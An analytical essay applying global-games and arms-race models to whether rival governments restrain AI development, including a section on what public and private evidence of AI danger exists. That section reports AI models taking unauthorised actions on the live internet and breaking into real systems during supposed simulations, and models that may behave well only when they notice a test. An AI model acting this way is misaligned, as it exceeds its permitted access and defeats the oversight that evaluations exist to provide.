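*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) applied global games to a problem with a very large number of players. The European Exchange Rate Mechanism had been open to attack for at least two years, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year, before speculators brought them down in the early 1990s. A theory with two equilibria could explain why an attack was possible, but not its timing.

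In the model, a government has fixed its exchange rate above the market rate. Each speculator decides whether to sell the currency, at a cost of t. If the government gives up the fixed rate, each speculator who sold gains the fall in the currency, R, minus t. If the government defends the rate, they lose t. Speculators who stay out get 0. Defending the rate costs the government more when more speculators sell or the economy is weaker. So for each state of the economy, there is a share of speculators, a, whose selling is just enough to make the government give up. A stronger economy means a higher a and a smaller R.

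If everyone knew the state of the economy, there would be three zones. In the weakest economies, the government gives up defending the currency even if nobody attacks. In the strongest, the currency would fall by too little to cover the cost of attacking. In between, the currency is what Morris and Shin call "ripe for attack", and speculators might all attack or all stay out. But if each speculator sees the state of the economy with a small private error, the currency falls whenever the economy is at or below a single critical state and survives otherwise. This explains the timing of a crisis without relying on a sudden, unexplained change of mood.

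Morris and Shin also gave a formula for the critical state when the errors are tiny. They reasoned that a speculator at the threshold sees an even chance that the attack will succeed, so that R/2 = t. Heinemann (2000), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, a comment that took over the paper's title, showed that this is right only if the attack needs exactly half the speculators. A speculator at the threshold treats every share of attackers as equally likely. The chance that at least a share a will attack is therefore 1 − a, and the correct condition is

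(1 − a)R = t.

Morris and Shin accepted the correction and used this condition in their later survey.

The mistake led Morris and Shin to wrong conclusions about policy. Their formula omits a, the share of speculators an attack needs to succeed, so they concluded that speculators' total wealth hardly matters when information is precise and that capital controls do little good. Under Heinemann's condition, both matter. When speculators are richer, a smaller share of them can force the government to abandon its currency peg, so crises are more common. Capital controls raise the share needed and make crises rarer. A higher cost of selling also makes them rarer, as it did in the original formula.

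A central bank can also raise the share of speculators needed for a successful attack in advance, for example by arranging a line of credit with foreign banks. In Morris and Shin's survey, when information is nearly perfect, this works entirely by building confidence. Speculators expect fewer others to attack, so they stay out themselves, and the bank doesn't use the credit to beat off an attack it would otherwise have lost.

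### A coalition for restraint

Joining a coalition, like attacking a currency, is worthwhile only if enough others do the same. Suppose many governments are deciding whether to join a coalition for restraint. The coalition holds if the share that joins is at least 1 − θ, where θ is the danger level, so it needs 60 per cent of governments when θ is 0.4 but only 20 per cent when θ is 0.8. One reason might be that clearer danger makes the remaining governments easier to win over. Joining lowers a government's payoff by c, and each member gains 1 if the coalition holds. A member therefore gets 1 − c if it holds and −c if it fails. A government that stays out gets 0.

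With a cost c of 0.3, each member of a successful coalition gets 0.7. If the danger level θ were common knowledge and between 0 and 1, both everyone joining and nobody joining would be equilibria. With private signals, a government at the threshold treats every share of members joining as equally likely. The chance that the share reaches the 1 − θ needed for success is then θ, so joining has an expected payoff of θ − c. The coalition holds when the danger level is above 0.3 and collapses when it is below.

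With normally distributed errors and all danger levels equally likely beforehand, the cutoff in θ is exactly 0.3 for errors of any size. If σ is 0.1, governments join when their signals are above about 0.248. A government with that signal sees a 30 per cent chance that the coalition will hold, so paying 0.3 for a prize of 1 just breaks even on average. At θ = 0.35, the coalition needs 65 per cent of governments and gets about 85 per cent. At θ = 0.25, it needs 75 per cent and gets about 51 per cent, so it fails and about half the governments lose the 0.3 they paid.

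The gap between the best outcome and the selected one remains, but is narrower than for two equal rivals. A coalition of all governments would hold at any danger level above 0, but between 0 and 0.3 it fails because too few governments expect enough others to join. The gap equals the cost of joining, so a subsidy that cut the cost to 0.1 would lower the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.1.

Heinemann's correction matters a lot here. If governments at the threshold saw an even chance of success, the expected net gain from joining would be 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 at every danger level, and there would be no cutoff. The size of the required coalition also matters, as *a* does in the currency model. If the coalition needed ten percentage points more members at each danger level, the cutoff would rise from 0.3 to 0.4.

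The example assumes that only members benefit. This fits a coalition that shares chips, safety research or market access among its members, but fits poorly if the main benefit is a lower risk of a worldwide disaster, which outsiders would enjoy too. If a successful coalition gives every outsider a benefit of g, the cutoff becomes c/(1 − g), which is 0.6 when c = 0.3 and g = 0.5. If g rises to 0.7 with c unchanged, an outsider does as well as a member of a successful coalition, and no government has a reason to join at any danger level below 1. Speculators don't have this problem, because those who stay out gain nothing when the currency falls.

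### More players and more choices

*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) extended the uniqueness result to games with many players and many ordered choices, in the limit as the noise shrinks toward zero. For AI training, the choices could be no limit, a loose cap, a tight cap and a full halt. The result requires that the players' choices be strategic complements and that more restraint become more attractive as the danger rises.

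Their proof extends the observation that two different thresholds can't both be equilibria. Suppose that every danger level was equally likely beforehand, and that the elimination has left a range of rules from the most cautious to the most reckless. Under the reckless rule, a government needs worse evidence than under the cautious rule before it takes each step towards restraint. We can shift the reckless rule towards lower signals by a distance d, just far enough that it is at least as restrained as the cautious rule at every signal and matches it at one signal, x.

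A government with signal x whose rivals follow the shifted rule expects the same behaviour from them as a government with signal x + d whose rivals follow the original reckless rule. The only difference is that the danger is greater at x + d, so the second government should choose more restraint. But the rules prescribe the same restraint for both governments. This is a contradiction unless d is zero, in which case the two rules are the same and there was no range.

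Basteck and colleagues prove that, when both dominance regions exist and the noise is tiny, the outcome at a given danger level depends only on the payoffs at that level and the distribution of the errors. The outcome at θ = 0.4, for example, does not depend on how close 0.4 is to a dominance region, even though the elimination starts there. Nor does it depend on how likely extreme dangers were beforehand or what the payoffs would be at other danger levels.

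The distribution of the errors is a more serious complication. Frankel and colleagues found that two sets of governments with the same payoffs and equally tiny errors can end up with different outcomes if their errors are distributed differently. Basteck and colleagues collected the known results on when this can happen.

| Players | Two choices each | Three choices each | Four choices each |
|---|---|---|---|
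| Two, with the same payoffs | Shape never matters | Shape never matters | Shape can matter |
| Three or more, with the same payoffs | Shape never matters | Shape can matter | Shape can matter |
| Two, with different payoffs | Shape never matters | Shape can matter | Shape can matter |
| Three or more, with different payoffs | Shape can matter | Shape can matter | Shape can matter |

The restrain/race game, the cautious leader with its reluctant follower, and the coalition for restraint are all cases in which the shape never matters.

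Counting thresholds helps explain the pattern for two unequal governments. If each has two choices, it has one threshold, and all that matters is the chance that one government's signal is above its threshold when the other's is exactly at its own. If the errors change shape, the gap between the two thresholds can widen or narrow to restore that chance. With three choices, each government has two thresholds. That makes four chances to preserve but only three gaps to adjust, so a change in the errors can leave at least one government unwilling to follow its old rule. If one government has only two choices, there are as many gaps as chances, however many choices the other has. Basteck and colleagues use this to prove that the shape of the errors doesn't matter in such games either.

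For governments with the same payoffs and two choices each, the result holds even if some have much more precise evidence than others. Morris and Shin give an example with three players. Suppose restraint yields θ if at least one other government restrains and θ − 1 if neither does, and that two governments have far more precise evidence than the third. At its threshold, the third government sees a 2/3 chance that both others restrain and a 1/3 chance that neither does. Each well-informed government sees a 1/6 chance that both others restrain, a 1/2 chance that only one does and a 1/3 chance that neither does. Although none of them treats the three possibilities as equally likely, all three see a 1/3 chance of restraining alone, so the threshold is 1/3, the same as under Laplacian beliefs.

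This result may not hold when the players differ in size. Morris and Shin describe a version of the currency model, developed with Corsetti and Dasgupta, that has one large trader among many small ones. Which outcome is selected depends on how precise the large trader's information is compared with everyone else's. A world with one or two AI powers and many smaller states may resemble that model more than it resembles the coalition of equals, and then it would matter who has the better evidence. But suppose each government needs some minimum chance that all the others will restrain before it restrains too. If these minimum chances add up to less than 1, restraint is the outcome even in an unequal group, whatever the shape of the errors.

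Adding a middle option can change the outcome even if nobody chooses it. Basteck and colleagues give an example with three lenders, each of whom can keep 1 unit of cash or lend it to a firm. An unsecured loan pays 0 if neither of the other two lends, 2/3 if one does and 2 if both do. These payoffs average 8/9, which is less than the 1 from keeping the cash, so nobody lends. Now the firm also offers a secured loan, which pays 2/3 even if neither of the others lends. It pays 4/3 if one other lends or if both others make secured loans, and 3/2 if both others lend and at least one of their loans is unsecured.

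When lenders choose between keeping their cash and making a secured loan, lending pays 10/9 on average and everyone would lend. When they choose between a secured and an unsecured loan, the secured loan pays 13/9 on average and the unsecured loan 14/9, so all three make unsecured loans. The option of a secured loan makes unsecured lending less risky, because each lender can expect the others to make at least a secured loan. A modest cap on training runs might do the same for a full halt, if a government would lose little by keeping to the cap alone and if halting were less frightening when its rival kept to the cap. That is a reason to negotiate limited measures even when they would do little by themselves.

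Frankel and colleagues' result also assumes that all the uncertainty is about a single number, the danger level. Governments are unsure about many other things, such as what a lead in AI would be worth or how much falling behind would hurt them. If each government has only two choices, this does not matter, since van Damme and Carlsson's theorem allows for noise in every payoff. With more choices, uniqueness can fail if a series of improving replies leads back to where it started, and Veiel (2025), in *Essays on Information Economics*, shows that a simple game is enough for this to happen. In his example, two players have four choices each, and one would rather err slightly high while the other would rather err slightly low. If one government prefers to err towards too much restraint and its rival towards too little, their private doubts may not narrow the possible outcomes to one.

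## What changes when some of the evidence is public?

Two governments that each get a private reading of 0.6 will restrain if they have no other evidence. Suppose a published report also gives a reading of 0.4, and each government knows the other has read it. With typical errors of 0.1 in the private readings and 0.2 in the report, each government's estimate of the danger drops only to 0.56, which is still above the old threshold of 1/2. Both now race anyway, because the report has changed what each expects the other to do.

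Morris and Shin add a public signal to the game. Both governments see the same reading y, which has a normally distributed error of typical size τ, and each also has its private reading x, with an error of typical size σ. The rest of the restrain/race game stays the same.

### A threshold that depends on the report

A government now combines the two readings and gives more weight to the more precise one. Its estimate of the danger is

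(σ²y + τ²x) / (σ² + τ²).

With σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, the private reading gets 80 per cent of the weight and the public reading 20 per cent. In equilibrium, a government restrains if this combined estimate is above a threshold κ (kappa), which solves

κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)),

where

γ = (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²).

The left side is the danger level that a government at the threshold estimates, and the right side is the probability it assigns to its rival racing. The government is still indifferent when the two are equal, but that probability, which was always 1/2 without the report, now depends on y.

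Suppose κ is above y. The public reading pulls a government's estimate down, so the government reaches an estimate of κ only if its private reading is higher still, at κ + (σ²/τ²)(κ − y). Its best guess of both the danger and the rival's private reading is κ. So it expects the rival to have a lower reading than its own, and therefore to fall short of the threshold. That expected shortfall is √γ(κ − y) standard deviations.

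With σ = 0.1, τ = 0.2 and a public reading of 0.4, γ is about 3.5 and the threshold is about 0.73. A government needs a private reading of about 0.815 to reach it. A government with that reading expects its rival's to be around 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so it sees a 73 per cent chance that the rival's reading is below 0.815 and the rival races.

If the public reading is 0.6 instead, the threshold falls to about 0.27, and a private reading of 0.185 is enough for a government to restrain. Two governments with private readings of 0.4 would have raced without the report, but with it their estimates are 0.44 and they restrain. In this model, public evidence favours restraint only when the public reading is above 1/2. A reassuring report can start a race between governments that would have restrained on their private evidence alone.

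With σ fixed at 0.1, the thresholds in the combined estimate are:

| Public error τ | γ | κ if y = 0.4 | κ if y = 0.5 | κ if y = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.15 | 11.7 | 0.98 | 0.07, 0.50 or 0.93 | 0.02 |

### When several outcomes return

In the bottom row, a public reading of 0.5 gives three solutions. Suppose both governments use the highest threshold, 0.93, and A's estimate of the danger is 0.9. A will restrain if it sees at least a 10 per cent chance that B will too. But B restrains only if its private reading is above about 1.12, and A sees a 5 per cent chance of that, so A races. If both use the lowest threshold, 0.07, A restrains with the same estimate. In both cases, each government's threshold is its best reply to the other's. The middle solution is also an equilibrium,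 but a fragile one, since a small shift in one government's threshold leads the other to shift its own slightly further.

The elimination of bad choices still begins at the extremes, but it stops at 0.93 on the way down and at 0.07 on the way up. If two governments each have a private reading of 0.4 and share a public reading of 0.5, they both estimate the danger at 0.43 and could either restrain or race, whereas on private evidence alone they would have had to race.

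Morris and Shin prove that there is a single threshold for every public reading if γ is no more than 2π, or about 6.3. This limit comes from the slope of the normal curve. As κ rises, the left side of the equation rises one for one, while the right side rises at a rate of at most √(γ/2π). When γ is no more than 2π, that rate never exceeds 1, so the two sides can be equal only once. When γ is above 2π, there can be three solutions, but only for public readings near 1/2 (between about 0.45 and 0.55 when σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.15).

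The public evidence does not have to be better than the private evidence for this to happen, or even as good.

| Private error σ | Several outcomes are possible if τ is below | That limit as a multiple of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.174 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.053 | 5.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.017 | 17 |

When the errors are small, one outcome is guaranteed only if the private error is less than about 3.5 times the square of the public error. So the earlier result, which held however accurate the private tests became, depends on the public evidence not improving too fast at the same time. Better private tests bring the threshold back to 1/2 if the public error is fixed, but better public evidence with a fixed private error eventually brings back the several equilibria of the original table.

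How much each government's payoff depends on the other's choice also matters. If a government lost 2 rather than 1 by restraining alone, the limit on γ would fall from 2π to π/2, and with σ = 0.1 several outcomes would be possible whenever τ was below 0.24. Morris and Shin give a similar condition for payoffs that aren't linear. The more a player's payoff depends on what others do, relative to the true state of the world, the more precise the private evidence has to be to guarantee a single outcome.

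### The publicity multiplier

Even where there is only one threshold, public evidence affects behaviour more than its accuracy would justify. Morris and Shin measure this by asking how far a government's private reading has to move to offset a change in the public one and leave the government indifferent. They divide the answer by the movement that would be enough if the government cared only about estimating the danger. The ratio is the publicity multiplier. At a public reading of 1/2, where it is largest, it equals

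(1 + (τ²/σ²)√(γ/2π)) / (1 − √(γ/2π)).

With σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, the multiplier is about 15. If the public reading rises from 0.50 to 0.51, a private reading 0.0025 lower would leave the estimate of the danger unchanged, but the private reading at which a government is indifferent falls by about 0.039. Nearly all of the difference arises because each government knows that its rival has seen the same rise. The multiplier grows without limit as γ approaches 2π, the point beyond which there are several possible outcomes instead of one.

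Morris and Shin write that the multiplier is very small when private evidence is very accurate. By their own formula, the total effect of public evidence becomes small, but the multiplier rises. If σ is 0.01 and τ is still 0.2, raising the public reading from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the private cutoff by only about 0.0008, which is still about 31 times what the information about the danger would justify.

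They also consider the case where both kinds of evidence become very precise together, with σ² equal to a constant c times τ⁴. There is still one threshold if c is below 4π, and γ approaches c/2. Their example has c = 1 and a public reading of 1/3. They print a threshold of 0.7, but their formula gives about 0.57, and a threshold of 0.7 would need a c of about 4. Their point still holds at 0.57. With τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the public reading gets only 1 per cent of the weight in a government's estimate, yet it moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.57. A government at that threshold has a private reading about 0.002 higher than its best guess of its rival's. Since the two readings typically differ by only 0.014 or so, even this small gap raises the chance that the rival races from 50 per cent to 57.

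Some evidence from markets fits the idea. Morris and Shin describe a study by Chwe of advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final, where the price per viewer is unusually high. Viewers who see an advertisement there learn about a product and also learn that millions of others have just heard of it. Chwe guessed in advance which products people want more when others buy them, such as computers that share software, and which they don't, such as batteries. He found that sellers of the first kind paid the premium. This evidence is indirect because it concerns what advertisers believe, not how buyers reason. Experimenters have since tested public signals in the laboratory.

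### Public evidence that comes from the players themselves

In Morris and Shin's model, the accuracy of the public reading does not depend on how good the private tests are. Angeletos and Werning argue in *Crises and Prices* (2006) that this is unrealistic, because people in a crisis watch market prices and what others do, and both reflect what others privately know. Better private evidence then improves the public evidence too.

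Angeletos and Werning's game has the same structure as the coalition for restraint. When the public evidence has a fixed error τ, several outcomes are possible if the private error σ exceeds about 2.5τ². Angeletos and Werning then let the players trade an asset before they choose. The asset's payout depends on the true state, and its unpredictable supply keeps the price from revealing that state exactly. Traders with more precise evidence bet on it more heavily, so the price reflects more of what they know and less of the random supply. The error in the price is proportional to σ².

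If the price error is 10σ², where σ is the private error, then a σ of 0.2 gives a price error of 0.4 and only one possible outcome. Halving σ to 0.1 cuts the price error to 0.1, and several outcomes become possible. If the public error had stayed fixed at 0.4, there would still be only one. In this model, very small private errors therefore guarantee several possible outcomes, whereas under Carlsson and van Damme's theorem they guarantee one.

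Governments deciding whether to restrain AI can see market prices, though they would not usually trade in the market first. The price of insurance against AI accidents might serve as public evidence, as might the share prices of companies that make AI chips. The value of those shares, however, depends on whether governments restrain. Angeletos and Werning show that when an asset's payout depends on the players' choices, its price can have more than one equilibrium value. If a low chip-maker share price led governments to expect others to join a coalition, more would join, and the low price would turn out to be right. A high price could also turn out to be right, if it led governments to expect others to stay out and fewer joined as a result.

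Angeletos and Werning get similar results when players see a noisy public measure of how many others are acting. They acknowledge that players can't literally react to choices others are making at the same moment. They also worked out a version in which some players move early and the rest see roughly what the early ones did. For AI, chip orders or the pace of data-centre construction could provide this signal.

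The conclusion depends on how the public evidence arises. In an extension, Angeletos and Werning let the asset's payout depend partly on factors unrelated to the game. The price then contains some error however precise the private evidence becomes, so precise enough private evidence again leads to a single outcome. A chip maker's share price surely depends on much besides the danger of AI.

### Spying and sharing

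Private evidence about a rival can also bring back several possible outcomes. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2015) modifies Rubinstein's game, in which two players' computers confirm each message until one gets lost. In the modified game, chance decides which player hears the news first, and each player also gets a private, slightly unreliable report of how many messages the other has received.

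With the payoffs for a danger level of 0.4, restraint becomes possible. Suppose A restrains once it has received two messages, counting the original news, and B restrains once its spies report that A has received two, provided B has received at least one itself. A can rely on its own count because B's spies are watching it, and B can rely on its spies because A acts on that count. If each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, this works as long as the spies are wrong less than about a quarter of the time.

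B could instead act on its own count while A relies on spies, or they could require three messages, or ten. They could also both race regardless of what they hear, as in Rubinstein's original. So the spies make restraint possible but not certain, and the two governments still have to settle on the same arrangement. *Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021) reaches a related result, finding several equilibria when players' private information about one another's actions is precise enough.

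Governments could also tell each other what they have found. If each saw the other's reading exactly, and both knew it, the two readings would be public evidence and the original table would apply again. In *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing*, Mahdavifar, Beirami and colleagues (2015) study the case in which every player sends its reading to every other, but each copy arrives with an error. They prove that comparing one's best estimate of the danger with a fixed threshold can no longer be an equilibrium.

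The reason is that two sets of evidence can give A the same estimate of the danger but different expectations about B. Suppose A's own reading is 0.4 and its copy of B's reading is higher. A could reach the same estimate of θ from a high reading of its own and a low copy of B's. B is more likely to be alarmed in the first case, because B gives its own reading more weight than its copy of A's. A therefore has a better reason to restrain, even though its estimate of the danger is the same. Mahdavifar and colleagues show that a more general rule, which considers each piece of evidence separately, does work if the errors are large enough. They suspect that no such symmetrical rule exists for some smaller errors.

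All this assumes that the governments report their readings honestly, which they may have reasons not to do.

### Who sees the evidence of AI danger?

Wilkinson and colleagues write that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. They want AI developers to expand trusted ways of sharing this data with governments, so that officials have the facts in a crisis.

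Several companies have let an outside evaluator see more than the public does. METR, a nonprofit, tests advanced AI models and reviews what companies write about the models' risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted risk report and other materials for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

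By the autumn the gap between private and public evidence was wider, at least at Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of the company's August report to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic did not veto or redact their review, though it could have.

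METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, came out two weeks later. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that rival developers could use the confidential details to move faster. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

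*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, describes one known difference between the public and private versions of the August report, which concerns research speed. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI large but less than double. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the two versions would make nearly the same estimate, but only readers of the private one would know how close it was to the threshold of two.

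The United States has become more secretive about its own tests. A small centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), assesses advanced models. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, but by November the centre had not resumed them (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). It had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

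The rules for testing are secret as well. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later refused to give a nonprofit that had sued for them key documents about the framework, despite an agreement in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Some public work continues through partners. In October, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks, the first to come out of its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A rival government learns less about what American officials have found from a published test than it would from published results.

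Britain's AI Security Institute has continued to publish at least some of its alarming findings. On 4 August it reported that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without the usual safeguards. The institute therefore sees how models behave in conditions that ordinary users never create. The US and Chinese governments can both read what it publishes, and each knows that the other can.

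The *International AI Safety Report*, by Yoshua Bengio and many others, is a public signal in the same sense. Wilkinson and colleagues use the 2025 edition's division of AI risks into malicious use, malfunction and harm to whole social systems. A review of published research can give governments a common starting point, but it can't correct for evidence that companies and testing bodies have withheld.

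Outsiders find it much harder to judge what China's testing bodies see in private. The inspections that Wilkinson and colleagues think China can't accept would cover training processes as well as model weights. Foreign testers can still examine models whose weights Chinese companies release openly, but a finished model doesn't show what went wrong during training or what the developer's own tests found.

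### How large are σ and τ?

Nobody has measured either error in the model's units. That would require expressing the danger as a fraction of what a government loses by restraining alone, which no test of an AI model does. The evidence does suggest the direction of some of the errors.

Private evidence about AI can be quite inaccurate even for those with the best access. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of such tests but missed a fourth incident, from January, which it found only in August when it came across more transcripts while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).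 METR adds that much of the redacted evidence on research speed could plausibly be read in several ways, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. A government that relies on summaries from companies would presumably have even less accurate evidence, so σ is probably not tiny.

The private error is also unlikely to be the same for both rivals. American officials can ask American companies for test results, and Chinese officials mostly can't. If τ is 0.2, a government with a private error of 0.1 gives public evidence 20 per cent of the weight in its estimate, but one with a private error of 0.3 gives it 69 per cent. The better-informed government can then predict much of what its rival thinks from published reports alone.

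If private and public evidence are about equally precise, the model has a single outcome only when both errors are above about 0.33. Errors that large seem possible for AI, where experts who have seen the same material disagree about what it means. But errors half that size, which would allow several outcomes, seem possible too, so we can't tell whether the rivals' game has one outcome or several.

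The American decision to stop publishing test reports probably makes the public evidence noisier (a larger τ), which would push the game towards a single outcome with a threshold near 1/2. Whether that favours restraint depends on what the reports would have contained, since alarming reports would have lowered the threshold and reassuring ones would have raised it.

Withholding examples from a company's public report causes a different problem. If American officials have seen the withheld examples and Chinese officials haven't, the Americans will be more worried about the danger without being much more confident of Chinese restraint. The two governments could correct for the omission if both knew that the public version was rosier than the private one, and each knew that the other knew.

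Rivals may also share errors without sharing evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well whenever it notices a test, American and Chinese testers could both wrongly find it safe. Unlike a public signal, this flaw leaves each government with no idea whether its own reading is above or below its rival's, so the threshold stays at 1/2 if there is no public evidence. But both readings are too low by the same amount, so the governments may race at a danger level at which they would have held back if the tests had been accurate.

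American and Chinese testers could get a first estimate of these quantities by examining the same model separately and comparing their results. The differences would show how large their independent errors are, but the comparison would not reveal errors that both made.

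## What have models of arms races shown about private fear?

If American and Chinese testers compared their results, each government would learn how far their evidence differed, but not how badly the other wanted to race. Economists have studied such private motives mainly in models of arms races and war, where a country may build weapons or attack only because it fears its rival will.

### Schelling's burglar

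Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other suspects that he is. Schelling wanted to know whether a small temptation to attack could grow into a large one in this way, even between people who reason correctly. He called this growth a "multiplier" effect.

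His first model produces no multiplier. Each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5. Each side also has a known probability of attacking when it should not, through accident or irrationality. If that probability is 20 per cent for each, two sides that plan to hold back each have an expected payoff of 0.64. A side that plans to attack a rival that plans to hold back has an expected payoff of 0.4. So both plan to hold back, and each side's risk of attacking stays at 20 per cent. If the probability is above 50 per cent for either side, both attack at once. Second-guessing does not add to the risk, because each side knows the other's probability and can see whether the other has a reason to attack.

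Schelling deliberately assumed the probabilities were public knowledge, because with private estimates he would have had to specify what each side guessed, what it guessed about the other's guess, and so on without end.

He did find a multiplier when fear changes the probability of an attack. A country that thinks an attack has become more likely will want its warning system to react to weaker signs. It then misses fewer real attacks but has more false alarms, such as mistaking seagulls for bombers, and a false alarm may lead it to attack by mistake. Its rival sees that risk rise and makes its own warning system more sensitive too. The process may stabilize or keep escalating, depending on how steeply false alarms increase with sensitivity.

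### How a few committed racers can start a race

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found a way to keep the estimates private. Two states each decide whether to build new weapons, which is what racing means here. Each knows its own cost of building, c, which may be political or moral as well as financial. It knows only how likely the various costs are for its rival. A state's payoffs are:

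| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 0 | −d |
| State races | μ − c | −c |

A state loses d if only its rival has new weapons, and gains μ (mu) if only it has them. If it thinks its rival will race with probability p, it should race when its own cost of racing is below (1 − p)μ + pd.

Suppose d is 1, μ is 0.04, and a state's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.8. A state with a cost below 0.04 races whatever its rival does. The chance that a rival is such a state is 5 per cent, which is enough that every state with a cost below 0.088 should race too. That raises the chance of meeting a racer to 11 per cent, so states with slightly higher costs should also race. The chance keeps rising, to 18, 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 per cent. At the next step every state races, even though in about nine pairs out of ten both states would have liked joint restraint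 best.

Making committed racers rarer does not prevent the race. If μ were 0.0008, only one state in a thousand would be committed, but the process would still end with every state racing, though it would take more steps.

Whether the contagion spreads depends on how costs are distributed across states. Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition" is that F(c) × d must be at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the chance that a state's cost is no higher than c. In the example, F(c) × d is 1.25c, so the condition holds. It fails if few states are nearly as ready to race as the committed ones. Suppose 5 per cent of states had costs below 0.04 and nearly all the rest had costs between 0.4 and 0.8. A state with a cost of 0.4 would race only if it put the chance of its rival racing at about 38 per cent or more. It would put that chance at only about 5 per cent, so the contagion would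 stop. Baliga and Sjöström point out that an earlier model by Kydd, which has only two kinds of state, greedy ones and ones that want security, has no such contagion.

The process also needs doubt on both sides. If everyone knew that A's cost was 0.5, A would not race over a 5 per cent chance that B was committed. B would know this and would race only if it was committed.

### Private motives and private evidence

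In a global game, each player's private information is a noisy signal about something that affects both players. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each state instead privately knows its own cost of arming, which is independent of the other's. Baliga and Sjöström think this fits arms races because the benefits of new weapons often depend on the particular leader or country. A leader may value the prestige of leading a nuclear state, for example, or need to please a constituency at home.

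If two states both have costs of 0.7, each would restrain unless it thought its rival more than about 69 per cent likely to race. Restraint is therefore risk-dominant, and by van Damme and Carlsson's theorem both would restrain if each had a precise private reading of the same situation. Each would then expect its rival to be about as reluctant as itself. When costs are independent, neither state learns anything about its rival from its own reluctance. Each sees an 88 per cent chance that its rival is readier to race than it is, and both race.

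So a single outcome can result from private information that is closely related, or from independent information that varies enough. Baliga and Sjöström credit Morris and Shin with clarifying this. In the earlier example of two governments that might each have a domestic reason to race, the doubts were independent, but joint restraint remained an equilibrium because the governments' motives varied too little. Real governments probably differ more than that in how much they value prestige or trust their own engineers.

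### What talk can do

Baliga and Sjöström then let the two states exchange non-binding messages, which don't affect payoffs, before they choose. Every state wants its rival to show restraint, whatever it plans to do itself, so one might expect them all to send the same reassuring message. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an honest code, in which the half more inclined to race say "Hawk" and the rest say "Dove", makes a race certain.

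Their solution divides states into three groups by cost. Normal states, which have the highest costs, and very tough states, which have the lowest, both say Dove. Fairly tough states, which fall in between, say Hawk. If both states say Hawk, both restrain, because each has shown that it is not one of the very tough states, which always race. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both race. If both say Dove, a normal state restrains and a very tough one races.

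In the example where one state in a thousand is committed, about 93 per cent of states are normal, 5.6 per cent are very tough and 1.6 per cent are fairly tough. A normal state says Dove because it would lose more by racing than by taking a 5.6 per cent chance of losing 1. A fairly tough state loses only about 0.05 by racing, so it would rather say Hawk and know what its rival will do. A very tough state says Dove because that gives it the best chance of racing alone.

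Both states are certain to race without talk, but with it they both restrain 86 per cent of the time and both race less than 4 per cent of the time. In the remaining 10 per cent or so, a very tough state takes advantage of a normal one. Baliga and Sjöström show that some deception of this kind is unavoidable if talk is to prevent any races. When committed racers are more common, at 5 per cent of states, both sides restrain only 44 per cent of the time.

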